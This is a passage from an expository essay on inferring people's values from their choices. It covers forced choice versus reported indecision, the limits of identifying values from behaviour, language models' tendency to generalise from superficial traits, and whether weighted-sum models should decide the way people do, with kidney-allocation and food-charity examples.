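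If everyone else voted the same way both times, six of the seven undecided voters must have chosen X in the forced vote. If each had flipped a fair coin, six or more would have chosen X only about 6 per cent of the time. They may have slightly preferred X, or they may have shared some habit for getting past a hard question, such as picking the younger patient. The forced result doesn't show which, though this affects whether X deserves to win.

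Flanigan and Si report that participants in such kidney experiments often used the option to express indecision. They also found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 kidney interviews that Keswani and colleagues conducted. Hedging is weak evidence of indecision, since people who say "I think maybe" often have a clear preference and are only being polite.

Using language models in place of people may hide this indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 of the dilemmas from McElfresh and colleagues, 60 times each. Among people, 17.31 per cent of answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24 to 6.19 per cent for the models. These figures measure different things, because the human answers came from different people and each model's answers came from one system. More relevant here, the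 models rarely chose a coin flip when they could, unlike people. Further training on a small set of human decisions made them express more indecision, though it still didn't match the human pattern. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate what forcing an answer costs. Their simulated people compared candidates described by five features, and because the researchers had set the true weights, they could measure the errors in the fitted ones. When these people were torn or indifferent, they tossed a coin, went by their most important feature or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The computer assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry answers. Flanigan and Si then measured how much value the fitted weights lost when choosing among five candidates, relative to the gap between the best and worst candidate:

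| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Largest possible loss in one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small enough that a test on random decisions might not reveal the problem, but the errors in the weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. When people fell back on their most important feature, the model exaggerated that feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs, which made them look more single-minded than they were.

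In further simulations, simulated people could report that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si measured the error as the sum of the gaps between the true and fitted weights, which can range from 0 to 2. At a moderate level of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. When the computer discarded the undecided answers, the error after 100 questions was 0.34. It was 0.16 even when people gave the forced answers that the Bradley–Terry model is designed for.

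Reports of indecision help narrow down how much weight someone gives each consideration. If she picks A, the considerations for A probably outweigh those for B, by a little or a lot. If she is torn, the two sides must be nearly equal, and fewer sets of weights produce that balance. Discarding her undecided answers loses this information and leaves an unrepresentative set of questions.

The computer learned about as fast when people didn't say whether they were torn or indifferent as when they did. The distinction still matters for how to use the model. A volunteer who is indifferent between two pantries will probably be happy to let an algorithm choose, while one who is torn may want to decide for herself.

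Real people may not do as well as the simulated ones, who reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise and followed the response model the computer assumed. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. They also had the computer choose the most informative questions, and the benefit could be smaller with random ones. The simulations are a good reason to try the extra answer with real participants, but not to expect gains of the same size.

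### Whether people have to choose

One defence of forced choice is that somebody has to make the decision. A van with one load of food has to go somewhere, and a kidney can go to only one patient. If a model learns that a person is torn, it still has to recommend something. Forcing an answer also makes people think, and it can reveal a slight preference they would otherwise not mention.

This is a good reason to ask people what they would do if they had to choose. But their answer may not express a settled view, and the person doesn't have to be the one to break the tie. A hospital can toss a coin between two patients, and a charity can leave the decision to its dispatcher. Equal treatment also doesn't have to leave a decision open. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat lives equally by ignoring age and gender, or by having no way to detect them. It can still be programmed to choose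 based on the number of people in its path.

The defence is strongest when there is no acceptable way to break a tie and the person must live with the choice herself. Someone torn between two treatments has to take one or neither, and a slight preference is better guidance than none. The defence is weaker when she is helping to set a policy for other people, because the policy can include a lottery or human review.

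A survey can get both kinds of information by offering "equal", "torn" and "this shouldn't count" alongside the two options, then asking anyone who gives one of those three answers which option they would pick if they had to. In the imaginary kidney vote, six of the seven undecided voters would then pick X, so X would still win by ten votes to six. The hospital would also know that seven of the sixteen voters had been undecided, and could consider whether a coin flip would represent them better than a rule that always favours X.

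## Checking whether the answers point to one set of values

A questionnaire can cover everything a person cares about without showing which of those things decided her answers. This happens when two considerations nearly always favour the same option.

Suppose a volunteer cares only about food access, meaning how easily people in an area can get fresh food. In 95 of every 100 pairs of pantries she compares, the one in the area with worse access is also in the poorer area. A model based only on poverty correctly predicts 95 per cent of her answers, and it does just as well on held-out questions if they contain the same mixture. The model is wrong on all the remaining pairs, such as when one pantry is in a poor area beside a supermarket and the other is in a better-off area with no shop.

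Identifiability is the property that the answers are compatible with only one set of values. In this case it depends entirely on the few pairs where poverty and access part. A survey of 40 questions would contain two of them on average, and about 13 per cent of such surveys would contain none. Without any, the answers fix only the sum of the two weights. If pantry A is ahead by one unit on both features, these three Bradley–Terry models make identical predictions until the features conflict:

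| Weight on poverty | Weight on food access | Probability of A when both favour A | Probability of A when poverty favours A and access favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A standard penalty on squared weights would select the middle row, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². The fitted model would then seem to show that she cares equally about both, even though the equal split comes from the penalty rather than from her answers.

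The agreement score hardly distinguishes the two models. If she gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time, the correct model matches 90 per cent of her answers on average and the poverty model matches 86 per cent, a difference of two answers in a test of fifty.

The food charity's questions did not pair very high income with very high poverty, which caused a mild form of this problem. The problem is much worse when a language model encodes the options. Wojtowicz and colleagues use 4,096 numbers per option, so forty answers leave at least 4,056 independent directions in which the weights could change without altering any fitted prediction.

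### What unlimited data would leave open

Better questions would settle the volunteer's case. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask what would remain unsettled even with unlimited data. They study multi-step tasks in which a reward function gives points for each step, and a person prefers the course of action with more points in total.

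Their method groups together all reward functions that would produce the same data. More of that data can't distinguish between the members of a group, but the data are still sufficient for a given purpose if every member leads to the same result. For example, the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score doesn't affect a choice between charities.

How much pairwise comparisons can determine depends on what people compare. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to total points, unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of a task determine the points for every step that can occur. Comparisons of complete trips determine less. Suppose a driver's trips all start and end away from the depot. Adding five points to every step into the depot and subtracting five from every step out would leave each trip's total unchanged, ignoring the discount that Skalse and colleagues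 apply to later steps. We therefore can't tell from her answers whether she likes being at the depot, but this doesn't matter if the model only has to choose among such trips.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about their values than one who never does. Suppose pantries A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 to one volunteer and 3, 1 and 0 to another. If neither makes mistakes, they give the same answer whenever they are asked to choose between two pantries. With Bradley–Terry noise, the first picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and the second 88 per cent, so asking repeatedly reveals the difference. This difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. A trip with an even chance of ending at A or C is worth 1.5 to both volunteers, so the first should choose B instead and the second should take the chance.

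Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise. If someone makes mistakes because she is tired, and makes them as often on easy questions as on close ones, a Bradley–Terry model will wrongly count them as evidence of how much she cares.

Watching what people do leaves different parts of their values undetermined than asking them to compare outcomes does. A driver might regularly visit a pantry that is open half the time. Finding it open might be worth 10 points to her and finding it closed 0, or open might be worth −90 and closed 100. Both average 5, and her decision to go depends only on the average. If the pantry starts opening nine days in ten, the first set of values makes the trip worth 9 and the second makes it worth −71. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from this kind of data can imply any value for actions whose odds have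 changed. The proof requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of each step. Asking the driver whether she would rather find the pantry open or closed would rule out the absurd second set.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data leaves fewer possible sets of values than either kind alone, provided each rules out some that the other doesn't. Most of the sources they examined have similar gaps within a single environment, so they suggest observing people in several. These results assume that people answer exactly according to the model, which they acknowledge is unlikely.

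### When the person's mistakes are also unknown

Without that assumption, far more explanations are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her habits and errors. Any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π explains her behaviour π.

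Suppose a volunteer always picks the nearer pantry. At least four explanations fit:

| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Short drives | She picks what she values most |
| Long drives | She picks what she values least |
| Nothing | She picks the nearer pantry regardless |
| Feeding the neediest | Habit overrides what she values |

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that every reward function R is compatible with every pattern of behaviour π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so perfect agreement between a model's predictions and the person's answers would not rule out any set of values.

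When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and they show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. The simplest pair that explains her behaviour produces π when its planner is applied to its reward function, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair. A few more instructions turn π into an absurd explanation, such as "she values nothing and does π", or "she gets a point for each thing she does, and she tries to get points". These explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one.

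Another explanation reverses both parts of the true one, so that her supposed values are the exact opposite of her real ones and she always aims for the opposite of those supposed values. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. One could design a language that gives the true explanation the code "0" and makes all the others enormously long, but only by knowing the true explanation beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, the true explanation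 may be as simple as the absurd ones, and the mirror image would still be about as simple.

They conclude that inferring values from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game with a very strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging her chances by how confidently he has played. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would usually show which is true, but only because we assume she would then act to get what she wants.

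### Clicks, cravings and preferences

The same difficulty affects everyday products. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that learns what to order by recording what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she has been buying small bags to limit how many she eats. Because she finishes these quickly, the pantry orders large ones. It predicts what she will eat very accurately, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

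They use the term "inversion problem" for learning a mental state that the data don't measure directly. They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. Converting those times into distances requires a theory of how sound travels through water, no matter how many echoes are recorded. Similarly, more records of what someone eats improve predictions of what she will eat but don't show which snacks she regrets.

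In an audit of Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that the algorithm that orders posts ranked those by friends of another race lower for American users, and those by friends of another religion lower for Indian users. Yet when asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued these about as much as posts by friends from their own group. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern, and people decide whom to add as a friend more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Together these findings make it plausible that the post-ranking algorithm had learned quick reactions that users would not defend.

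### How much modest assumptions help

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that we can use what we already know about people to infer their values, and a weak assumption may be enough to rule out the absurd explanations. For example, if we assume that people generally do better by their own values than if they tried to frustrate them, we can rule out the mirror-image explanation, in which people hold the opposite values and act against them.

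People's mistakes can even help reveal what they value, if an observer knows what kind of mistakes they make. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), reaching either of two rewards means risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can learn which one she wants.

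*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much various assumptions help in inferring people's values from their behaviour. The researchers simulated twelve kinds of person moving around a grid with rewarding and harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half also acted partly at random. A neural network inferred from their movements which squares they valued. The researchers then planned the best route according to the inferred values and measured how much real reward it earned.

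| What the computer assumed about the person | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over the twelve kinds |
|---|---|
| She plans in the same way on every grid | 2.6% |
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She plans well, apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| She plans in the same way on every grid, starting from the guess that she plans perfectly | 86.4% |
| She plans in the same way on every grid, and her values on some grids are known | 89.5% |

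The method that assumed only consistent planning was almost useless for inferring values, as the theory predicts, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent when the same method started from the guess that the person plans perfectly. But the values it inferred earned 2.6 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 88.5 per cent when it started from that guess. Choosing the version that better predicted moves would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worse at inferring values. Without the starting guess, the reward figure was the same for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that the network had put everything it learned into the planner and nothing into the values.

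A stronger assumption can give even better results, but it is riskier. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning formula, the inferred values scored 98.1 per cent for the perfect planner but only 8.7 per cent for a planner whose only flaw was noise.

The experiment used simulated people on small grids, and Shah and colleagues note that real people probably make different mistakes in different tasks. It still supports the reply, since a rough assumption that people are fairly sensible eliminates most of the nonsense. It doesn't settle finer questions, such as how much of a volunteer's preference for short drives is habit.

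Answering those questions requires different data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as reading to the end or commenting, and treating a gap between them as a warning. A small survey of what people want on reflection could then show how to interpret the much larger record of clicks. Where several motives remain possible, they propose reporting a "psychological uncertainty interval", so that the smart pantry could keep ordering vegetables with confidence while marking the Doritos as uncertain. They concede that formal methods for most of this don't exist yet. Search engines are a partial success, since they now correct for people's habit of clicking on whatever is at the top of the list.

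### A test that separates values from superficial traits

Steinhardt (2017), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, argues that we should trust an inferred quantity only if it supports good predictions in many different situations, including ones unlike those the model learned from. He gives the example of margarine consumption, which can predict the divorce rate well without having anything to do with divorce.

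*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to test language models. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain the treatment options, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learned what she valued would recommend doctors who explain things well, whatever their specialty, while one that learned the coincidence would recommend family doctors.

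In the test, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user made between two AI assistants. Each assistant combines a value with a superficial trait, and the user always picks the same combination. For example, the user may always pick an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The model must then predict whether the user would pick an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The researchers count how often it predicts that the user will pick the assistant with the value they chose before.

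They took eleven values from W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance. Each of nine models answered 12,000 questions. Random guessing would follow the value half the time, but the models did so 30 per cent of the time, and every one of them was below 50. In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, or told them explicitly to generalise from the underlying value:

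| Model | Standard question | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

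Larger models did no better than smaller ones overall. Results varied more by value, from well below average for keeping promises to 51 per cent for tradition. Reading 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. This makes sense because every example tied the value to the trait in the same way.

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with people in three studies. In the first, participants rated whether each contrast was a deep value or a shallow preference. Their non-neutral ratings matched the researchers' labels 70 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent when the analysis kept only the superficial traits selected for the benchmark. In the second, participants learned which value a user put first, and in 91 per cent of 200 trials they predicted that the user would choose the assistant that matched it. In the third, participants matched assistants to descriptions of their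 values and traits with 98 per cent accuracy.

None of these studies asked people to work out what the user cared about from the examples alone, as the models had to, so there is no human score to compare with the 30 per cent. The examples also fit both explanations perfectly, since a user who cared about formal speech would have made the same choices. The researchers chose to score the value as the correct answer. The result therefore shows that the models lean towards the superficial trait when the evidence is evenly balanced.

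The models scored only 33 per cent overall, which is more worrying because they had an explicit instruction that left no doubt about what to look for. They did well when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they seem to have trouble recognising a value from a series of choices.

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect overlap is a worst case and that people don't always choose according to their values. The models they tested read examples in a prompt and were not trained on a person's choices. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may give different results.

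### Asking about the pairs on which models disagree

A model builder can apply the same principle without knowing which features overlap. She fits several models that predict the answers about equally well, searches for pairs of options for which the models predict different choices, and asks the person about those pairs.

A researcher can get different models by leaving out a different feature each time and refitting. A neural network has no list of features to leave out, so she can instead train several copies from different random starting points. She keeps every model that correctly predicts at most one or two fewer answers than the best model, then runs them on thousands of pairs that people haven't been asked to compare.

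For the volunteer, suppose three models survive, and the computer finds these two pairs:

| Pair | Poverty only | Both equally | Food access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is ahead by 0.6 on poverty, B by 0.2 on access | A | A | B |
| A is ahead by 0.2 on poverty, B by 0.6 on access | A | B | B |

If she answers B both times, only the access model fits. If she answers B and then A, none of the three models fits, so either she made a mistake or she is considering something that all three leave out.

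Only one random question in twenty would distinguish the poverty model from the access model, so one chosen question is as informative as about twenty random ones. A single answer doesn't have to settle which model is right. If she gives her usual answer 90 per cent of the time, that answer favours the right model by nine to one, and two such answers to separate questions favour it by 81 to one.

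The chosen pairs will often be unusual, because the models agree on ordinary ones. The volunteer may never have thought about a well-off suburb without a shop, and may form her preference on the spot, so it helps to repeat such questions later and ask for her reasons. The modeller should also leave her answers out of the agreement score, having chosen these pairs knowing that at least one model would get each of them wrong.

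Some disagreements between models don't need to be resolved. If the surviving models differ only about deliveries the charity would never make, the charity can use any of them, although someone should repeat the search if the charity expands into new areas.

Agreement among the models doesn't prove that they are right. If nobody recorded which pantries have refrigerators, none of the models can take refrigerators into account, and comparing the models won't reveal the omission. Models of the same type, fitted to the same answers, are also likely to make the same mistakes, so it helps to include one of a different kind, such as a set of rules the person wrote herself.

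The search can also fail because no pair would separate the models. One model may represent the volunteer's preference for short drives as one of her values, while another represents it as a habit she would like to lose. If both give distance the same weight, they predict the same answer to every pair, so more comparisons would not help. Separating them would require a different kind of question, such as whether she thinks distance ought to count.

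## Comparing how the model decides with how the person decides

When several models predict a person's answers about equally well, we can choose between them by asking which one decides the way she does. Around 1960, psychologists were already debating whether a model has to decide the way the person does, after finding that very simple formulas could predict experts' judgements.

### Formulas that predict a judge

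In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) describes two judges who each rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. He fitted a weighted-sum formula to each judge's ratings. The formula's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both judges repeated the task several days later and gave somewhat different ratings. Hoffman found that the formula accounted for virtually all of the consistent variation in one judge's ratings and about 82 per cent of it in the other's.

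Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction wouldn't reveal how a judge thinks. If a judge combines two positive scores, X and Y, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same result, so no rating could show which one the judge uses. Hoffman compared this to describing a mineral by its chemical formula. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. Mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite, so Hoffman called a formula that predicts a judge a "paramorphic representation". He thought a scientific model could still be useful without resembling what happens inside the judge.

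The judges also divided 100 points among the nine pieces of information to show how much each one mattered to them. The less predictable judge's points matched the formula's weights well. The other judge's points differed noticeably from the weights, although the formula predicted that judge's ratings almost perfectly.

A psychologist known as D gave a more elaborate account of how he judged people's sociability. He said that some test scores mattered only when they were extreme, and others only in pairs. A formula based on this description had a correlation of 0.88 with his ratings, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. That may be true of D, but by Hoffman's own argument, the weighted sum's better predictions don't show that D was adding up scores. The formula may also have been a poor translation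 of D's description.

### Why crude weights predict well

Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* summarises a large body of research in which weighted sums predicted outcomes such as students' grades better than experts' intuition did. In most of that research, researchers chose the weights that best predicted the outcome. Dawes calls a linear model improper if its weights were not optimised this way, and he argues that even improper models predict well.

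Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights could outperform human judges. He pointed out that researchers code each feature so that higher values point towards the outcome. This coding captures much of the useful information, so the exact weights matter less.

A model can also predict a person's preferences well with the wrong weights. Suppose two volunteers both favour needier and nearer pantries, but one gives need and nearness equal weight and the other gives need three times as much weight as nearness. If the differences between pantries in need and nearness are independent and follow equally wide bell curves, the volunteers will choose the same pantry 85 per cent of the time. If needier pantries also tend to be nearer, with a correlation of 0.5, they will agree 91 per cent of the time. A model that replaces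 a person's thresholds with straight lines can likewise predict her answers well.

### Models that outperform the person

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted to a person's judgements could be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the eleven test scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses.

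| Whose ratings | Correlation of the ratings with the diagnoses | Correlation of the fitted model with the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The typical psychologist was slightly less accurate than a formula fitted only to that psychologist's judgments. This was generally still true when Goldberg fitted the formulas on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones.

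His explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, and so rate the same patient differently on different days. These random errors can only make them less accurate, and the formula doesn't reproduce them. But it also drops anything sound in the psychologist's thinking that a weighted sum can't express. The model's advantage over the person is

Δ = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

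Rₛ measures how well the model's weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C measures whether the psychologist tends to be right when departing from the model. The term before the minus sign is the model's gain from being consistent, and the term after it is its loss from being simple. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. For the averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists, the loss was again about 0.05, but the gain was only about 0.04 because averaging had already removed much of the noise.

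Goldberg's result gives a reason to doubt that a model should decide exactly as the person does. Suppose a volunteer intends to weight need twice as heavily as distance but sometimes misreads a number. A model with those weights will follow her policy more reliably than she does. When its answer differs from hers, she may well say that the model's answer is right.

The reply is harder to apply to values than to diagnoses. Goldberg could tell whether a psychologist's departures from the formula were errors or insights because he knew the patients' actual diagnoses. Nobody has a similar record of what the volunteer values, so a wrong prediction doesn't show whether the volunteer made a mistake or had a good reason that the model can't express.

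Repeating the questions can help tell them apart. If she keeps giving the answers that the model mispredicts, the model is missing part of her policy, perhaps an exception for pantries that volunteers can't reach safely in winter. In that case, smoothing out her answers makes her look more consistent by removing something she meant.

### How people said they chose who should get a kidney

Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the American public about kidney allocation, asking them to imagine that they had joined a hospital committee writing the rules. The participants said which facts about a patient should count, then thought aloud while making three choices between two patients. The choices were difficult, and two came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same patients again.

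| What the researchers found | Participants |
|---|---|
| Used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way | 10 of 20 |
| Changed an opinion they had expressed earlier | 4 of 20 |
| Expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements | 6 of 20 |
| Thought AI could be useful in these decisions | 13 of 20 |
| Wanted AI used cautiously, with substantial human oversight | 17 of 20 |

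Many participants used decision heuristics, which are shortcuts that ignore some of the information. P18 considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, reasoning that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it leaves one child or two. Some participants counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. P4 first compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependants only if these were close. P15 counted each patient's advantages as points. P17 gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways.

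A plain weighted sum can't represent most of these methods exactly. However, the twenty participants were recruited online, mostly women, and socially liberal on average, so the counts show that people reason in these ways but not how common each way is.

The interviews also give mixed evidence on whether people want a machine to copy their thinking. P8 worried that AI systems "don't think like me", but P12, P14 and P16 hoped that an AI would be more objective than they were about features on which they felt biased, such as dependants for participants who were parents.

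### A model with a rule for each feature

Cousins and colleagues designed a model that can represent some of these shortcuts. It works in two stages. In the first, an editing rule for each feature turns the recorded value into points. The rule can leave the value as it is, ignore it, count it only above a threshold, or give less for each additional unit. In the second stage, another rule combines the points to choose a patient. With the Bradley–Terry formula as the combining rule, the probability of choosing patient a over patient b is

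P(a over b) = σ(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(bᵢ)),

where hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on that feature. If every editing rule just multiplies the value by a weight, this is the ordinary weighted sum. P18's rule might instead give no points for zero dependants and two points for any other number. An editing rule can also depend on another feature, so that years of life gained might count for more when a patient has no dependants.

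Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms, which are basic conditions on how a person chooses:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Complementarity | The order in which the patients appear makes no difference |
| Weak transitivity | The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C |
| Codomain span | For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be a second patient who would produce that probability |
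| Non-interactive compositionality | The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both |
| Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same holds, except that certain features can alter how the others count |

Anyone who satisfies complementarity, weak transitivity and codomain span provably chooses as if each patient had a single score and an S-shaped curve turned the difference between two scores into the probability of picking one patient over the other. With the Bradley–Terry curve, for example, someone who picks A over B and B over C 73 per cent of the time each must pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. If the person also satisfies non-interactive compositionality, the score is a sum of separate points for each feature. Under the conditional version, those points can depend on the features that set the context.

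These conditions are weaker than the usual assumption of fixed weights, but they still exclude some of the reasoning in the interviews. Suppose P4 counts two patients as close when their expected gains are within five years of each other:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X and Y are close, so P4 picks X, who has more dependants. Y and Z are also close, so P4 picks Y. But X and Z are eight years apart, so P4 picks Z. These choices go in a circle, and no set of separate scores for the three patients can reproduce them.

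Cousins and colleagues say the axioms describe the process a person would ideally follow, and they acknowledge that people sometimes violate them. They also ask whether a model that rules out such violations matches how people actually decide or an idealised version of it. For P4, the model would probably match the idealised version.

### How accurate the two-stage model was

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected about kidney patients. In one study, 15 people gave an average of about 383 usable answers each, and the patients differed on four features. In the other, 40 people gave about 330 each, and the patients differed on five. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers who followed shortcuts like those in the interviews and made 1,000 comparisons each. The researchers fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each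 person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

For real people, the two-stage model was more accurate than the decision tree but no more accurate than an ordinary weighted sum, except in the larger study, where it was one percentage point better. Its advantage over the weighted sum was clearer for the simulated decision-makers, most of whom followed the kind of rule it was designed to represent. It didn't outperform its rivals for the exception, who counted how many features favoured each patient and picked the patient with more, perhaps because such counting can also lead to circular choices.

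The simulations show that the method can find a threshold when there is one. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to patients with any dependants and another point to those who had waited more than six years. The fitted editing rules rose close to both thresholds. Neither the weighted sum nor the decision tree showed these thresholds clearly.

With real participants, nobody knows what the right curves are. The fitted rules for one person suggested that a second dependant added little to the first, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. This model predicted 78 per cent of the person's held-out answers and the weighted sum 76 per cent, a smaller difference than the variation between random splits. Cousins and colleagues leave to future studies the question of whether people understand and trust such models. Until then, the curves are a plausible account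 of how this person decides.

The researchers also required each editing rule either to always rise or to always fall. That suits decisions about kidney patients, but it would misrepresent the food-charity participants who favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. The underlying theory allows rules that rise and then fall, so a modeller could remove this restriction.

### One dependant against five

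The two models can be almost equally accurate on a survey and still treat some patients very differently. Suppose a person gives two points to any patient with dependants, however many, and one point for every ten years of life gained. A linear model gives one point for each dependant and the same points for years. In the survey, patients are equally likely to have zero, one or two dependants, and one patient in each pair always gains five more years than the other, which is worth half a point.

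| Dependants of the two patients | Share of survey pairs | The person picks | The linear model picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 3/9 | The one who gains more years | The one who gains more years |
| 0 and 1, or 0 and 2 | 4/9 | The one with dependants | The one with dependants |
| 1 and 2 | 2/9 | The one who gains more years | The one with two dependants |
| 1 and 5 | None | The one who gains more years | The one with five dependants |

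The models can differ only on pairs in which one patient has one dependant and the other has two. They still pick the same patient in half of those pairs, because the patient with two dependants has an even chance of gaining more years. The linear model therefore matches 89 per cent of the person's answers, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Now suppose a patient with one dependant would gain 15 years and a patient with five would gain 10. The person picks the first patient by half a point, but the linear model picks the second by three and a half points, which a Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 0.97 probability of choosing the second patient. The linear model would pick the patient with one dependant only if they gained over 40 years more than the other patient.

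Changing the weight on dependants doesn't solve the problem. No weight does better than 89 per cent on this survey, and every weight that reaches 89 per cent also makes the model pick the patient with five dependants. The study of 15 participants had the same limitation, since none of its patients had more than two dependants. To find out whether a person uses a threshold, researchers would have to ask about patients with more dependants.

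### When the process matters

In this example, the difference in process matters because it changes who gets the kidney in a new kind of case. It can also matter when an ordinary patient's circumstances change. If the older of a patient's two children grows up and stops being a dependant, the person's score for that patient stays the same. The linear model subtracts a point, the same amount it adds for ten years of life, and the patient may lose the kidney as a result. A patient who wants to contest that decision needs to know whether the hospital intends to count dependants one by one.

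A model can also predict the right patient but explain the choice incorrectly. If the patient with two dependants would also gain more years, both models pick that patient, but the linear model's explanation includes the second child, which the person considers irrelevant. This is a serious fault if the hospital presents the explanation as the person's own view, but a minor one if the hospital only wants to forecast the committee's vote.

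Some differences in process don't matter. Hoffman's two formulas give the same result for every pair of positive scores, and nobody would object to a decision because the computer squared the numbers and took a root.

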